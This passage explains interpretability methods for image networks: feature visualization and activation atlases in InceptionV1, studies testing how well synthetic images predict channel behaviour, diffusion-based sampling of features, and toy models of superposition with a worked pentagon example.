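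Regularization lowers the activation that the search reaches. In one of Lucid's examples, the search for channel 476 of mixed4a scored 2,420 without transformations, 1,853 with shifts of up to 2 pixels, and 1,196 with a full set of shifts, rotations and changes of size, which is about half the score without transformations.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert also described the image by its spatial frequencies instead of its pixels, and removed the correlations between its colour values. These changes leave the best possible image the same but alter which direction is steepest for the search, and they gave better pictures in fewer steps.

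Everything in an optimized image is there because it raised the objective, whereas a photograph that activates a channel also contains whatever else was in the scene. The optimized image may still give a wrong idea of the channel, and even a correct one is only one example of what activates it.

### Several pictures of one channel

A single example can leave out much of what activates a unit, as it does for unit 143 of mixed4a. The unit's picture contains eyes and downward curves, which might suggest that it detects the tops of dogs' heads. To find what else activates it, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert optimized several images at once, adding to the objective a *diversity term* that rewards differences between the images.

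The term compares images by their *Gram matrices*. For image a, the entry for channels i and j is

G_a[i,j] = Σ_xy h_xy,i h_xy,j

where h_xy,i is the value of channel i at position (x,y). The entry is large if the two channels are strongly active at the same positions. Treating each matrix as one long vector, the diversity term is

C = − Σ_a Σ_{b≠a} (G_a · G_b) / (‖G_a‖ ‖G_b‖)

Each fraction is the cosine of the angle between two images' matrices, so C is highest when the images use different combinations of channels.

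Suppose a layer has two channels and each image has two positions. In one image, both channels have the value 1 at the first position and 0 at the second, so every entry of the Gram matrix is 1. In another, the first channel has the value 1 only at the first position and the second channel only at the second, so the diagonal entries are 1 and the others are 0. Both images activate each channel equally often, but the cosine similarity between their Gram matrices is 2/(2 × 1.41) = 0.71, so the term distinguishes them. Swapping the two positions within an image doesn't change its Gram matrix. The term therefore doesn't reward moving a dog from left to right, but it may reward replacing the dog's face with its flank.

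With the diversity term, some of the pictures of unit 143 had no eyes, and one had curves that turned upwards. This suggested that the unit responds mainly to the texture of fur. Photographs from the dataset broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled a dog's coat. The same method produced four kinds of curvy pattern for unit 97 of mixed4a, several kinds of ball for unit 9 of mixed5a, and cats, foxes and cars for unit 55 of mixed4e.

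The number of images and the weight of the diversity term both limit what the optimization can find. Lucid's example for unit 9 optimizes four images together and multiplies the diversity penalty by 100. Four images cannot show ten patterns separately, and a pattern that activates the channel weakly will appear only if the gain in diversity outweighs the loss in activation.

Optimizing the pictures to differ from one another can also create differences unrelated to the channel. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found that unrelated details, such as eyes, sometimes appeared, and that the pictures of balls did not separate footballs cleanly from golf or tennis balls. Grouping real photographs by their activations and making a picture for each group, as other researchers had done, can give more natural divisions. But these groups cover only what is in the dataset, so they may be less helpful for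 predicting how the network responds to other images.

### Facets and mixtures

A channel can produce several different pictures without mixing unrelated ideas. Golf balls and footballs look different, but both are balls, so unit 9 may represent a single feature with several *facets*. If so, what the images that activate it have in common should predict its response to new images, such as an untested kind of ball.

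It is harder to find a common property for unit 55. Olah and colleagues returned to the unit in 2020 and rejected the idea that it responds to some subtle shared property, because its pictures contain a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. This is good evidence, but it rests on how the pictures look. A cat's face and the front of a car both have a symmetrical outline with two bright discs, so a more direct test would be to show the network two bright discs without fur or metal.

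Their list of what activates the unit (cat faces, fronts of cars and cat legs) also differs from the earlier one in *Feature Visualization* (cats, foxes and cars). So even when researchers have examined a channel closely, it is hard to be sure that the list is complete.

Many channels fall between the two cases. *Feature Visualization — Appendix*, the catalogue of all the pictures, notes that channels in mixed4e often react to several concepts, usually ones that look alike. One responds to both satellite dishes and sombreros. We could call it a mixture of two concepts if we classify objects by name, or a single detector of wide, shallow, round objects if we classify them by shape.

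How a channel computes its response provides some evidence that doesn't depend on names. *PURE* (2024) splits a neuron into two "virtual" neurons by grouping images according to how much each lower-level unit contributed to the neuron's response. One neuron split into lipstick and boar, which have little in common. Another split into white spots on dark round objects and white spots on birds' wings, which could well be facets of one idea. A channel can therefore respond through different lower-level units whether it detects unrelated things or facets of one idea, so the split doesn't show which it detects.

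*Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) warns that the picture of a polysemantic channel may show only one of its concepts or blend them into something harder to interpret. Its example is channel 1660, which responds to digital clocks and cauliflower. After the channel was split in two, one new channel responded to photographs of clocks much as the original had and barely responded to cauliflower, while the other did the opposite. The picture of the clock channel still contained a faint cauliflower pattern.

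Whatever causes such mixing, we can't tell from a high value of unit 55 alone whether the image contains a cat or a car. The network may still distinguish them using the other channels of mixed4e, as in the three-channel layer described earlier. To see such distinctions, we need to visualize more than one channel at a time.

### Adding and interpolating channels

The simplest way to combine two channels of the same layer is to maximize their sum, h_i + h_j. This is the same as visualizing the direction e_i + e_j, apart from its length. The black-and-white mosaic in *Feature Visualization* came from a sum like this. Lucid also adds channels from different layers. Optimization works just as well there, but the sum doesn't correspond to a direction in either layer's activation space.

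Lucid's scores roughly show how compatible two channels are. In mixed4a, channel 476 alone reached 1,151 and channel 465 alone reached 1,785. Together they reached 2,312, which is 79% of the 2,936 we would get if one image could score as high on both as two separate images do. Part of the gap could be chance, since the score for channel 476 alone varied between 1,147 and 1,281 in different examples. But the gap is larger than that variation, so the channels probably compete to some extent for the same pixels.

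The sum of two channels can be large without both being strongly active in the same place. One channel could supply most of the total, or the image could activate one on the left and the other on the right. A picture of e_i + e_j therefore shows what the two channels can do together, but it doesn't establish that the network uses their combination as a feature.

*Interpolation* replaces the sum with (1 − t)h_i + t h_j and makes a picture for each of several values of t. Lucid's example goes from channel 476 of mixed4a to channel 460, increasing t in steps of 0.25. Channel 476 produces patterns that look like art. Ovals already appear among these patterns in the second of the five pictures, where channel 460 has a weight of 0.25.

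The pictures are hard to compare because each search starts from different noise, so an eye may be in one corner of one picture and the opposite corner of the next. Lucid therefore builds the pictures partly from components they all share. It can also add a small penalty for differences in how neighbouring pictures activate certain layers. With the penalty, the search no longer optimizes only the two channels, and the tutorial describes this version as a mostly aesthetic experiment. Some of the finished sequence's smoothness comes from the method rather than the network. A smooth sequence also would not show that any of the directions between two channels is a feature.

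Both methods leave the choice of channels to the researcher. A layer with 528 channels has 139,128 pairs and about 24 million sets of three, and unequal or negative weights add more combinations. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert wrote that they had "almost no clue how to select meaningful directions". They also pointed out that interpolation shows how a few directions interact, while hundreds interact at once in a real image.

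### Groups of channels within one photograph

Each patch of a photograph produces an activation vector, which is a combination of channels that nobody had to choose. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues put these vectors in place of v and made a picture for every position in a layer. Together the pictures form a grid that shows what the layer represents in each part of the photograph. The researchers also made the pictures larger where the activation vector was longer, because a picture of a direction doesn't show how strong the response was.

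A patch often contains several things, and a picture of its whole activation vector shows them together. We can instead show a picture of each channel, ordered by activation. This is more informative than a list of channel numbers, but some channels are polysemantic, and there can be hundreds of pictures to look at. As a compromise, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues looked for a small number of groups of channels that tend to be active together in one photograph.

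They begin by arranging the layer's activations as a matrix A with one row per position and one column per channel. *Non-negative matrix factorization* then looks for two smaller matrices, neither of which has negative entries, such that

A ≈ WH

Each row of H is a group, which is a direction in activation space. The corresponding column of W shows where in the photograph the group is active. A layer with 14 × 14 positions and 528 channels has 103,488 activations. With six groups, W and H together have 4,344 entries, and the reader looks at six pictures and six maps.

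The ban on negative entries greatly narrows the possible groups. Suppose a photograph has some patches with only a cat and others with only a car. In the three-channel layer, their activation vectors are multiples of (1,1,0) and (1,0,1). Under the ban, only these two directions reconstruct the matrix exactly. If negative entries were allowed, any two different directions in the plane through these vectors would also work, such as cat+car and cat−car. Every vector in that plane has the form (a + b, a, b), so a vector without negative entries must lie between cat and car, and the two groups must be at the ends of that range to reproduce the pure patches.

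This result depends on using fewer groups than channels. If the photograph also contained trees and we used three groups, the three channels would reconstruct A exactly, and so would the concepts cat, car and tree. The factorization would then give us no reason to prefer the concepts to the channels.

With real activations, the reconstruction is only approximate. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues report that banning negative entries makes the groups less efficient at representing the activations, but that they seem more independent and more meaningful, though this wasn't measured. They also say that each photograph needs its own groups, and that reusing them on another would not work well. The method therefore summarizes a layer's response to one photograph and cannot serve as a list of the layer's features.

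### The Activation Atlas

*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, by Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, extends the technique of picturing whole activation vectors to a large dataset instead of one photograph. An atlas covers one layer of InceptionV1, and making it takes four steps.

Carter and colleagues first collect one activation vector from each of a million photographs. They leave out positions near the edges, where the border distorts the activations. They found that 100,000 vectors were often enough.

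Next, an algorithm called UMAP projects the vectors onto a plane. It is designed to keep vectors that are close in activation space close on the plane, but it cannot preserve all the distances. The plane's horizontal and vertical axes have no fixed meaning.

They then lay a grid over the plane and average the original, high-dimensional vectors in each cell.

Finally, they make a picture of each average and put it in its cell. For this step, they changed the objective for a direction v to

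(h_xy · v)^(n+1) / (‖h_xy‖ ‖v‖)^n

This equals the usual h_xy · v multiplied n times by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so an image scores well only if its activation vector points in nearly the same direction as v.

The three-channel layer shows why this helps. Let v be the cat vector, (1,1,0)/√2. A patch with a cat, a car and a tree, each of strength 1, has h · v = 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2. A patch with only a cat of strength 1.8 has h · v = 1.8, so the crowded patch scores higher under the ordinary objective. But the cosine between h and v is 0.82 for the crowded patch and 1 for the cat-only patch. With n = 1, multiplying by the cosine gives scores of 1.63 and 1.8, so the cat-only patch now scores higher. This matters because an average of activations shows which pattern the network produces, and the picture should reproduce that pattern without adding other features that overlap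 with it.

Each cell also has a label for the class that its vectors support most. Carter and colleagues estimate the support for a class from h · ∇_h s, where s is the class score and ∇_h s measures how fast the score rises with each channel. They average these estimates over the cell.

In the atlas for mixed4c, animal heads occupy one corner. Below them are fur and the backs of animals, then legs and feet on various kinds of ground, then bare ground, sand and water. Text, people and fruit have their own regions, and in the people region one can trace a path from a single person to a crowd. Carter and colleagues caution that they drew such paths on the flat map afterwards and don't necessarily know what the paths look like in the full activation space.

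### What whole vectors add to a catalogue of channels

The atlas and the catalogue differ most clearly at mixed5b, the last layer before the class scores. According to *Feature Visualization — Appendix*, the pictures of its individual channels are mostly nonsensical collages, and the channels no longer seem to correspond to particularly meaningful ideas. In the atlas of the same layer, the pictures correspond closely to the classes the network can choose. This suggests that just before the network makes its decision, its representation becomes harder to read one channel at a time rather than less meaningful, as one might conclude from the catalogue alone.

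An atlas also shows how combinations change between layers. Sand and water appear separately in mixed4c, and both support the class "sandbar". In mixed5b, they are combined in one picture. For "fireboat", the atlas of mixed4d highlights windows, cranes and water. The windows support "streetcar" more strongly than "fireboat", so the water helps the network distinguish the two classes.

Carter and colleagues tested some of what they saw in the atlases by altering photographs. One atlas picture that supported "great white shark" seemed to contain the red stitching of a baseball, perhaps because the stitching resembles a shark's teeth and pink mouth. When they pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, the network's top answer changed to "great white shark". A larger baseball changed it to "baseball".

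Carter and colleagues then tried ten such patches, each on 1,000 photographs of the relevant class. The patches changed the answer to the intended class for about two in five photographs, or about half when they chose the best corner and size for each photograph. They also tested patches of random noise, to make sure the effect wasn't due to covering part of the photograph. This is better evidence than the look of the pictures, because they used the atlas to predict a change in the network's behaviour and then produced it. But they selected the ten patches, used a single network, and say that not every difference visible in an atlas gives a working patch.

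The baseball example also shows that using whole vectors instead of channels doesn't eliminate mixed responses. Carter and colleagues use the term "multi-use" feature for a detector that reacts to different but similar-looking things. In their other example, the network seems to reuse its steam locomotive detectors for a scuba diver's metal air tank.

Averaging also creates mixtures. If half the patches in a cell contain only a cat and half contain only a car, their average in the three-channel layer is (0.71, 0.35, 0.35), the same vector as a single patch with a cat and a car of strength 0.5 each. The picture would show a combination that might never have occurred in any photograph. A rare feature can also disappear in the average. If one patch in a hundred also contains a tree of strength 1, the tree's average strength is only 0.01.

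Smaller cells reduce both problems, but they leave fewer vectors in each average and more pictures to look at. Carter and colleagues compare choosing a cell size to choosing the bin size in a histogram, and warn that a bad choice can hide important features. The projection's settings also affect the map. Carter and colleagues tried dividing the vectors into clusters instead of cells, but judged the resulting pictures harder to interpret.

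An atlas also omits combinations that are absent from the sample, even if the network could represent them, and it doesn't show which parts make up the combinations it does contain. If boats nearly always appear with water, their patches may produce one picture of a boat on water, and we couldn't tell from the atlas whether the layer has one direction for the scene or separate directions for boats and water.

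Offert (2017), in *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability*, had already argued against using a single image to represent a state inside a network, and suggested using many. An atlas uses many images, but his other concern still applies, that reducing dimensions and regularizing images are both ways of interpreting the network before a viewer sees anything. UMAP determines which vectors are neighbours on the map, and the constraints on the search partly determine what each average looks like.

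Carter and colleagues suspected that some form of matrix factorization might recover the parts that an atlas loses, but they did not yet know how. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) uses a related approach on layers mixed4a to mixed4e of the same network. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that learns a set of directions from many activation vectors and reconstructs each vector as a sum of a few of those directions. The same directions apply to every photograph, unlike the groups in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. The 2025 paper also draws a map with UMAP, but each point is a learned direction instead of a sampled activation vector. In a map for one set of filters in mixed4b, the directions for particular animals lie close together.

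## How far the synthetic image of a channel can be trusted

A complete set of channel pictures can omit features that the layer carries in combinations of channels. A picture can also misrepresent its own channel. In the three-channel layer, for example, channel 2 responds to cats and trees. Even if the pictures of all three channels were accurate, none would show a cat alone, though a filter in the next layer could pick out cats perfectly. If the picture of channel 2 showed only a tree, it would also misrepresent that channel by leaving out cats.

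Making pictures of other directions could reveal the cat feature that the channel pictures miss, but it wouldn't make any picture more accurate. The same optimization produces every picture, so if a channel's picture is misleading, the picture for the combination of channels that picks out cats may be too. Three studies published between 2020 and 2024 tested the accuracy of such pictures in InceptionV1. We can learn little from them about missing features, because someone could predict every channel's activations from its picture and still know nothing about features that no single channel carries.

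### Predicting which photograph activates a channel

Someone who has studied an accurate picture of a channel should be able to predict how the channel responds to new photographs. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. In each trial, a participant saw nine synthetic images that strongly activated one channel and nine that activated it as little as possible. The participant then saw two ImageNet photographs, one from among those that activated the channel most and one from among those that activated it least, and had to pick the one that activated it more. Random guessing would be right half the time.

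In other trials, participants saw real photographs instead of synthetic images. They saw the photographs that activate a channel most strongly, called its *natural exemplars*, alongside photographs with very low activations. The photographs they had to choose between were never among these reference images. In a third set of trials, participants had no reference images.

The ten participants chose correctly in 82% of trials with synthetic images and 92% with photographs, and did little better than chance without reference images. They were also more confident with photographs, and gave their correct answers about 3.7 seconds sooner. If we assume that participants either knew the answer or guessed, they knew it in 64% of trials with synthetic images and 84% with photographs. The synthetic images contain information about the channels, but the photographs, which Borowski and colleagues had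 included only as a baseline, were more useful.

A second experiment, with 23 participants, varied the number of reference images. With a single strongly activating image, accuracy was 64% for synthetic images and 73% for photographs. With nine high and nine low images, as in the first experiment, accuracy was 72% for synthetic images and 91% for photographs. Accuracy for photographs was nearly the same as in the first experiment, but accuracy for synthetic images was ten points lower, so it is hard to say exactly how much the synthetic images help.

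People who were familiar with convolutional networks did no better than people who weren't, which suggests that the participants' errors didn't come from inexperience with reading the pictures. The choice of channels doesn't seem to explain the errors either, since channels selected for having clear pictures gave only slightly higher accuracy than randomly selected ones, and the difference was not statistically significant. This comparison also bears on a worry Kriegeskorte raised in a 2015 review, that the units shown in publications may be exceptions. With ten participants, however, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

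A more serious objection is that photographs had an unfair advantage, because participants were also choosing between photographs. Someone can match one photograph of a dog to another without knowing whether the channel responds to the dog's eyes, its fur or the grass it is standing on. Borowski and colleagues reply that we explain a network mainly to understand how it behaves on natural images. This is a good reply if we only want to predict which photographs activate a channel, but it is less convincing if we want to know which part of a photograph is responsible.

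The test was also easy by design. Borowski and colleagues wanted to measure the best that people could do with the pictures, so they used photographs from opposite ends of the channel's range. They caution that people might do worse with less extreme photographs.

### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

Synthetic images are supposed to show which part of an image matters better than photographs do, since a photograph of a dog's eyes, for example, usually contains the rest of the face. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested whether such images help people predict the effect of changing an image.

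They took a photograph that strongly activated a channel and made two copies, covering a square of 90 × 90 pixels in each with a uniform colour. They positioned the square to make the activation as low as possible in one copy and as high as possible in the other. Participants saw nine reference images and had to say which copy activated the channel more. For example, if the reference images showed that the channel responds to eyes, a participant should choose the copy in which the eyes were still visible.

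Fifty people recruited online took the test with each kind of reference image. Two of the researchers also took it, to estimate how well a motivated expert could do.

| Reference images | Online participants | Two researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 67% | 69% |
| Photographs | 67% | 73% |
| Five photographs and four synthetic images | 67% | 68% |
| Photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66% | 70% |
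| None | 60% | 62% |

All four kinds of reference image helped the online participants a little, and none helped significantly more than the others. Simple rules that ignore the channel did almost as well. Choosing the copy with the less covered main object gave 63% accuracy, as did choosing the copy whose square hid the more uniform region.

The experiment therefore does not support the idea that synthetic images are better than photographs at isolating causes. But the photographs lost the large advantage they had in the earlier test, at least among the online participants. Part of that advantage may have arisen because the reference photographs resembled the ones people were choosing between.

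The task may have been too hard to reveal a difference. Even the researchers who designed it never did better than 73%. The square had a fixed size and shape, so it could not always cover exactly the part that mattered. In some trials, the two copies produced similar activations, and accuracy tended to be higher when the activations differed more.

Participants who saw synthetic images also agreed with one another the least. Zimmermann and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for complete agreement. It was 0.33 among people who saw photographs, 0.28 among people who saw no references, and 0.14 among people who saw synthetic images. Even if a synthetic image isolates what causes a channel to respond, people don't seem to agree on what that is.

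### How the network processes a synthetic image

Poor human predictions could mean that the pictures lack the relevant information or that people can't extract it. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, used a test that doesn't depend on human judgement. They made pictures of units in the last layer of InceptionV1, where each unit corresponds to one ImageNet class, so we know what it is supposed to detect. They then ran them through the network and checked whether the pictures activated the earlier layers the same way photographs of the class did.

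For each layer, they calculated three rank correlations between activations: r_same for two photographs of the same class, r_diff for photographs of different classes, and r_vis for a photograph and a synthetic image of the same class. They rescaled the last of these so that 0 means "no more alike than photographs of different classes" and 1 means "as alike as photographs of the same class":

(r_vis − r_diff) / (r_same − r_diff)

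If two cat photographs had a correlation of 0.5, a cat photograph and an aeroplane photograph 0.3, and a cat photograph and a synthetic cat image 0.35, the score would be (0.35 − 0.3)/(0.5 − 0.3) = 0.05/0.2 = 0.25.

The score stayed near 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. In those earlier layers, a synthetic image of a cat was about as similar to a photograph of a cat as a photograph of a pizza was. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualizations do not explain how the network processes natural images.

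This conclusion is stronger than the evidence warrants. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a mismatch in the early layers would be harmless, since a good picture of a cat could have different colours and edges from a photograph. The mismatch in the middle layers is more worrying, because those layers should respond to parts such as paws. But photographs of one class share surroundings as well as objects. Many aeroplane photographs contain sky, which raises r_same, and a picture that correctly left out the sky would have a lower r_vis. The main experiment also used only class units, so applying the result to channels in the middle of the network requires a further assumption.

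Natural exemplars would pass the test almost automatically because they are photographs, so passing it is weak evidence that an image explains a channel. Geirhos and colleagues describe passing the test as necessary but not sufficient for trusting a method. They also showed that someone who controls a network can make its visualizations show something unrelated while barely changing its accuracy. They therefore advise against relying on visualizations to audit a network that someone else has trained.

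### What the maximum leaves open

Geirhos and colleagues also ask how accurately a visualization would let us predict a unit's activation on other images if the optimization worked perfectly. They treat the unit as a function f that gives every image x an activation f(x) between 0 and 1. The visualization provides the images with the highest and lowest activations, along with the activations themselves, f_max and f_min.

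If we always predict the midpoint, (f_max + f_min)/2, we are never wrong by more than half the range. The theorem shows that no method can guarantee anything better if all we know is that f is a neural network. For any network f and any prediction method, there is another network f′ with the same two images and the same two activations for which the method is wrong by at least half the range on some image. We can't even be sure of predicting whether an activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

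Knowing more about f helps little. The result is the same if f is monotonic (it never falls as its inputs rise, or never rises). If f is convex, the error we can't rule out falls only from half the range to a quarter. Even a weighted sum of two inputs can be impossible to recover from its extremes. For inputs a and b between 0 and 1, the functions 0.9a + 0.1b and 0.1a + 0.9b both reach their maximum of 1 when a = b = 1 and their minimum of 0 when a = b = 0. But at a = 1 and b = 0, the first is 0.9 and the second is 0.1. Of the kinds of function in the analysis, only constants and straight-line functions of a single input are always determined by their extremes.

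The theorem concerns the worst-case function and the worst-case image. It allows any function that some network could compute, however unlikely training is to produce it, and the image with the largest error might be meaningless noise. The theorem is therefore compatible with people being right 82% of the time about the channels of a real network. People also have knowledge that the theorem leaves out. For example, they know that a channel that responds to one dog will probably respond to similar dogs. The theorem also can't explain why photographs did better than synthetic images. Geirhos and colleagues note that it extends to natural exemplars, because two functions can have the same top five or ten images and behave very differently elsewhere.

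Suppose a photograph contains a fraction x of the pattern in a channel's synthetic image, and two channels respond to x as follows.

| Share of the pattern, x | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation of channel A | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Activation of channel B | 0 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Photographs, out of 1,000 | 500 | 300 | 150 | 45 | 5 | 0 |

Both channels reach their maximum of 10 at x = 1, so they have the same picture. But channel A responds strongly only to a nearly complete pattern, while channel B responds to slight traces of it. On these 1,000 photographs, channel B exceeds half its maximum 200 times and channel A never does. None of the photographs reaches x = 1 because, as Geirhos and colleagues observed, optimized images usually activate units much more than natural images do. So everything the next layer receives from the photographs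 comes from the part of the curve that the picture doesn't cover.

The natural exemplars don't distinguish the channels either, because the same five photographs activate both most strongly. Comparing their activations, 3 for channel A and 9 for channel B, with the maximum would give a clue.

A channel may also respond moderately to something that its synthetic image doesn't show at all. Borowski and colleagues mention the criticism that activation-maximizing images may leave out features that bring a unit to only, say, 70% of its maximum. If a channel's activation reached 10 for dogs' heads and 7 for flowerpots, its image might show only a dog's head. Even a set of images made with a diversity term could miss the flowerpots.

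### Sampling images instead of maximizing

In a May 2026 preprint, *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues propose replacing the search for a maximum. They argue that an optimized image can be unrepresentative even when the optimization penalizes unnatural images. In a space with many dimensions, the most probable point may be very unlike a typical one. For example, if we draw 100 independent numbers from a standard normal distribution, the most probable list is all zeros. But a typical list, treated as a vector, has a length of about 10, and fewer than one in a million has a length below 5.

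They suggest describing a feature by a whole distribution of images. Let p(x) be the distribution of natural images and s(x) the activation of the feature. Among all distributions whose average activation reaches a chosen target, they look for the one closest to p, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The solution is

q(x) ∝ p(x) e^(β s(x))

where a higher target requires a larger β. Images with higher activations receive more weight, but there is no cut-off below which an image stops counting.

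For channel B with β = 0.5, this weighting gives a photograph with x = 0.4 about 20 times the weight of one with x = 0, because e³ ≈ 20. Photographs with x between 0.2 and 0.6 make up 89% of the total weight, and the five with x = 0.8 make up only 5%. A sample from this distribution would show that channel B responds to partial patterns, which the optimized picture and the top five photographs do not show.

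Zhou, Luo and colleagues generate approximate samples with a diffusion model, which turns noise into an image in many small steps, and nudge each step towards a higher activation. They tested the method mainly on DINOv3, a recent vision model, using features learned by a variant of the sparse autoencoder rather than single channels. For one feature, the samples at low activations contained green, court-like surfaces and line markings, often without a ball. At high activations, they consistently contained a tennis ball, while the surroundings varied more. Someone who saw only the high-activation samples would probably call it a tennis-ball feature and overlook its response to courts.

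Four people compared the method with MACO, a 2023 version of activation maximization, on 100 randomly chosen features. They rated how clearly each set of four images shared a concept, on a scale from 1 to 4, without knowing which method had produced the images. All four gave the new method a higher average score, but the difference was less than half a point for three of them and 2.55 points for the fourth.

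These ratings measure how clear the images are, but a clear image can still misrepresent a feature. The raters did not have to predict activations, and the comparison did not include photographs. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the new images would do better than natural exemplars in Borowski and colleagues' test.

The diffusion model also affects the result. When Zhou, Luo and colleagues replaced their model with one trained only on faces, the automatic scores for image quality fell. They acknowledge that preferring natural-looking images may hide unnatural patterns that the network uses. Another method, DiffExplainer (2025), searches for a text prompt whose generated images activate the target. Zhou, Luo and colleagues object that many features are too fine-grained to put into words.

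### Pictures as a source of hypotheses

Defenders of feature visualization can reply that a picture only needs to suggest hypotheses, which researchers then test by other means. *Feature Visualization* itself warns that the technique alone will never give a fully satisfactory understanding. Geirhos and colleagues recommend it for exploring a network but not for confirming what a unit does, and they advise always combining it with other methods, including images from the dataset.

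Some of the work on InceptionV1 followed this pattern. For example, Carter and colleagues used a picture in the Activation Atlas to predict that pasting a baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale would make the network mistake the whale for a shark. The prediction could easily have failed, and the test did not depend on whether the atlas picture resembled anything in a photograph.

Testing can eliminate wrong hypotheses, but it can't supply ones that the pictures didn't suggest. A researcher who saw only the shared picture of channels A and B would have no reason to ask how they respond to a faint trace of the pattern. Looking at photographs from the whole range of activations, much as Bolukbasi and colleagues did with sentences divided into five bands, would reveal the difference, since a photograph with x = 0.4 gives 0.3 in one channel and 6 in the other.

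## A small network that stores five features in two dimensions

A list of channels is incomplete if the layer is in superposition, with more features than channels. In the three-channel layer described earlier, linear readings could not have separated a fourth concept. But a reading followed by a ReLU isn't linear, and it can let the layer represent extra features as long as few of them occur together. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in *Toy Models of Superposition*, partly with networks so small that one can draw every feature's direction on paper.

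Shi and colleagues work through the smallest example, which stores two features in one number. Let f₁ and f₂ each be 1 when the feature is present and 0 when it isn't, and let h = f₁ − f₂. Reading the features as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h) gives the right answer if at most one of them is present. If both are present, they cancel and both readings are 0, as if neither were present. When each feature occurs independently in 5% of inputs, both are present in only one input in 400 on average.

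The ReLU readings then account for about 95% of each feature's variance, while the best linear reading of h accounts for only half, no matter how rare the features are. So a linear classifier, such as the ones in Net2Vec, can do badly on a feature that a ReLU would recover almost perfectly.

### The network and what it learns

The network takes a list x of n feature values, compresses it into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and tries to reconstruct the list:

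h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of W, written w_i, is the writing direction of feature i. The network reads the feature along the same direction, then adds a constant b_i (the bias) and applies the ReLU. The reading of feature i is therefore

x′_i = ReLU(Σ_j (w_i · w_j) x_j + b_i)

The features have no content. They stand for the activations of an imagined larger network that has a separate neuron for each one. Each x_i is 0 with probability S, the *sparsity*, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the loss

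L = Σ_x Σ_i I_i (x_i − x′_i)²

where I_i is the importance of feature i. An error on a feature with importance 1 costs twice as much as the same error on a feature with importance 0.5.

Elhage and colleagues trained this network with five features of different importance and two dimensions. When the features were dense, it gave perpendicular directions to the two most important ones and left out the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stored the four most important features as two pairs of opposite vectors, with each pair encoded as in h = f₁ − f₂. At 90%, it stored all five as vectors pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Without the final ReLU, such a network stores only as many features as it has dimensions, at any sparsity.

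Networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions behaved similarly. Over a wide range of sparsity, they stored about two features per dimension, in opposite pairs. At other sparsity levels, groups of features formed triangles, tetrahedra or pentagons, with each group in a subspace perpendicular to the others. Elhage and colleagues think there is a good chance that this geometry is partly specific to their model.

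The arrangement also depends on which features occur together. The network gave features that always appeared together perpendicular directions if there was room, and neighbouring directions if there wasn't. In the most crowded cases, it merged them into a single direction. It tended to give features that never appeared together opposite directions, since they could not cancel each other.

### The pentagon by hand

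Suppose five vectors stand 72° apart in a plane, each with squared length 1.447, and every bias is −0.447. These values follow from two conditions. When a feature has value 1, its own reading should be 1, so the squared length plus the bias must equal 1. Its neighbours' readings should be 0, so the squared length times cos 72° (0.309) plus the bias must equal 0. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives a squared length of 1/(1 − 0.309) = 1.447.

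The inner product of two neighbouring vectors is then 1.447 × 0.309 = 0.447. Vectors that aren't neighbours are 144° apart, and their inner product is 1.447 × (−0.809) = −1.171. If only feature 1 is active, with value 1, its own reading is 1.447 − 0.447 = 1. Its neighbours, features 2 and 5, read 0.447 − 0.447 = 0. For features 3 and 4, the sum is −1.171 − 0.447 = −1.618. The ReLU turns this into 0, so the network recovers all five values exactly from two numbers.

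It does less well when several features are active:

| Active features (value 1) | Reading of 1 | Reading of 2 | Reading of 3 | Reading of 4 | Reading of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.447 | 1.447 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.447 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.276 | 1.894 | 0.276 | 0 | 0 |
| All five | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When two neighbouring features are active together, they raise each other's readings too high, but the network still identifies the right features. When features 1 and 3 are active together, each has a reading of 1.447 − 1.171 − 0.447 = −0.171 before the ReLU and 0 after it, so both disappear. Feature 2, which lies between them, is absent but receives 0.447 from each, so its reading after the bias is 0.447. When all five features are active, their vectors add up to zero and h is the same as for an empty input, so no decoder could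 tell the two inputs apart.

The pentagon worked out by hand recovers a single feature exactly only if its value is 1. A value of 0.5 gives a reading of 0.276, and anything below 0.309 gives 0. Training uses values between 0 and 1, so it produces a slightly different pentagon. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, derived the best one for inputs with a single active feature. Its vectors have a squared length of 1.370 and its bias is −0.282. With this pentagon, a value of 1 gives a reading of 1.09 and a false reading of 0.14 for each neighbour, but a value of 0.5 gives 0.40. Its average squared error over the whole range of values is about half that of the hand-derived pentagon.

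### Why sparsity matters

In the hand-made pentagon, a single active feature causes no error. Two active neighbours produce a total squared error of 0.4, and two active features that aren't neighbours produce 2.2. How well the pentagon works therefore depends on how often features are active together.

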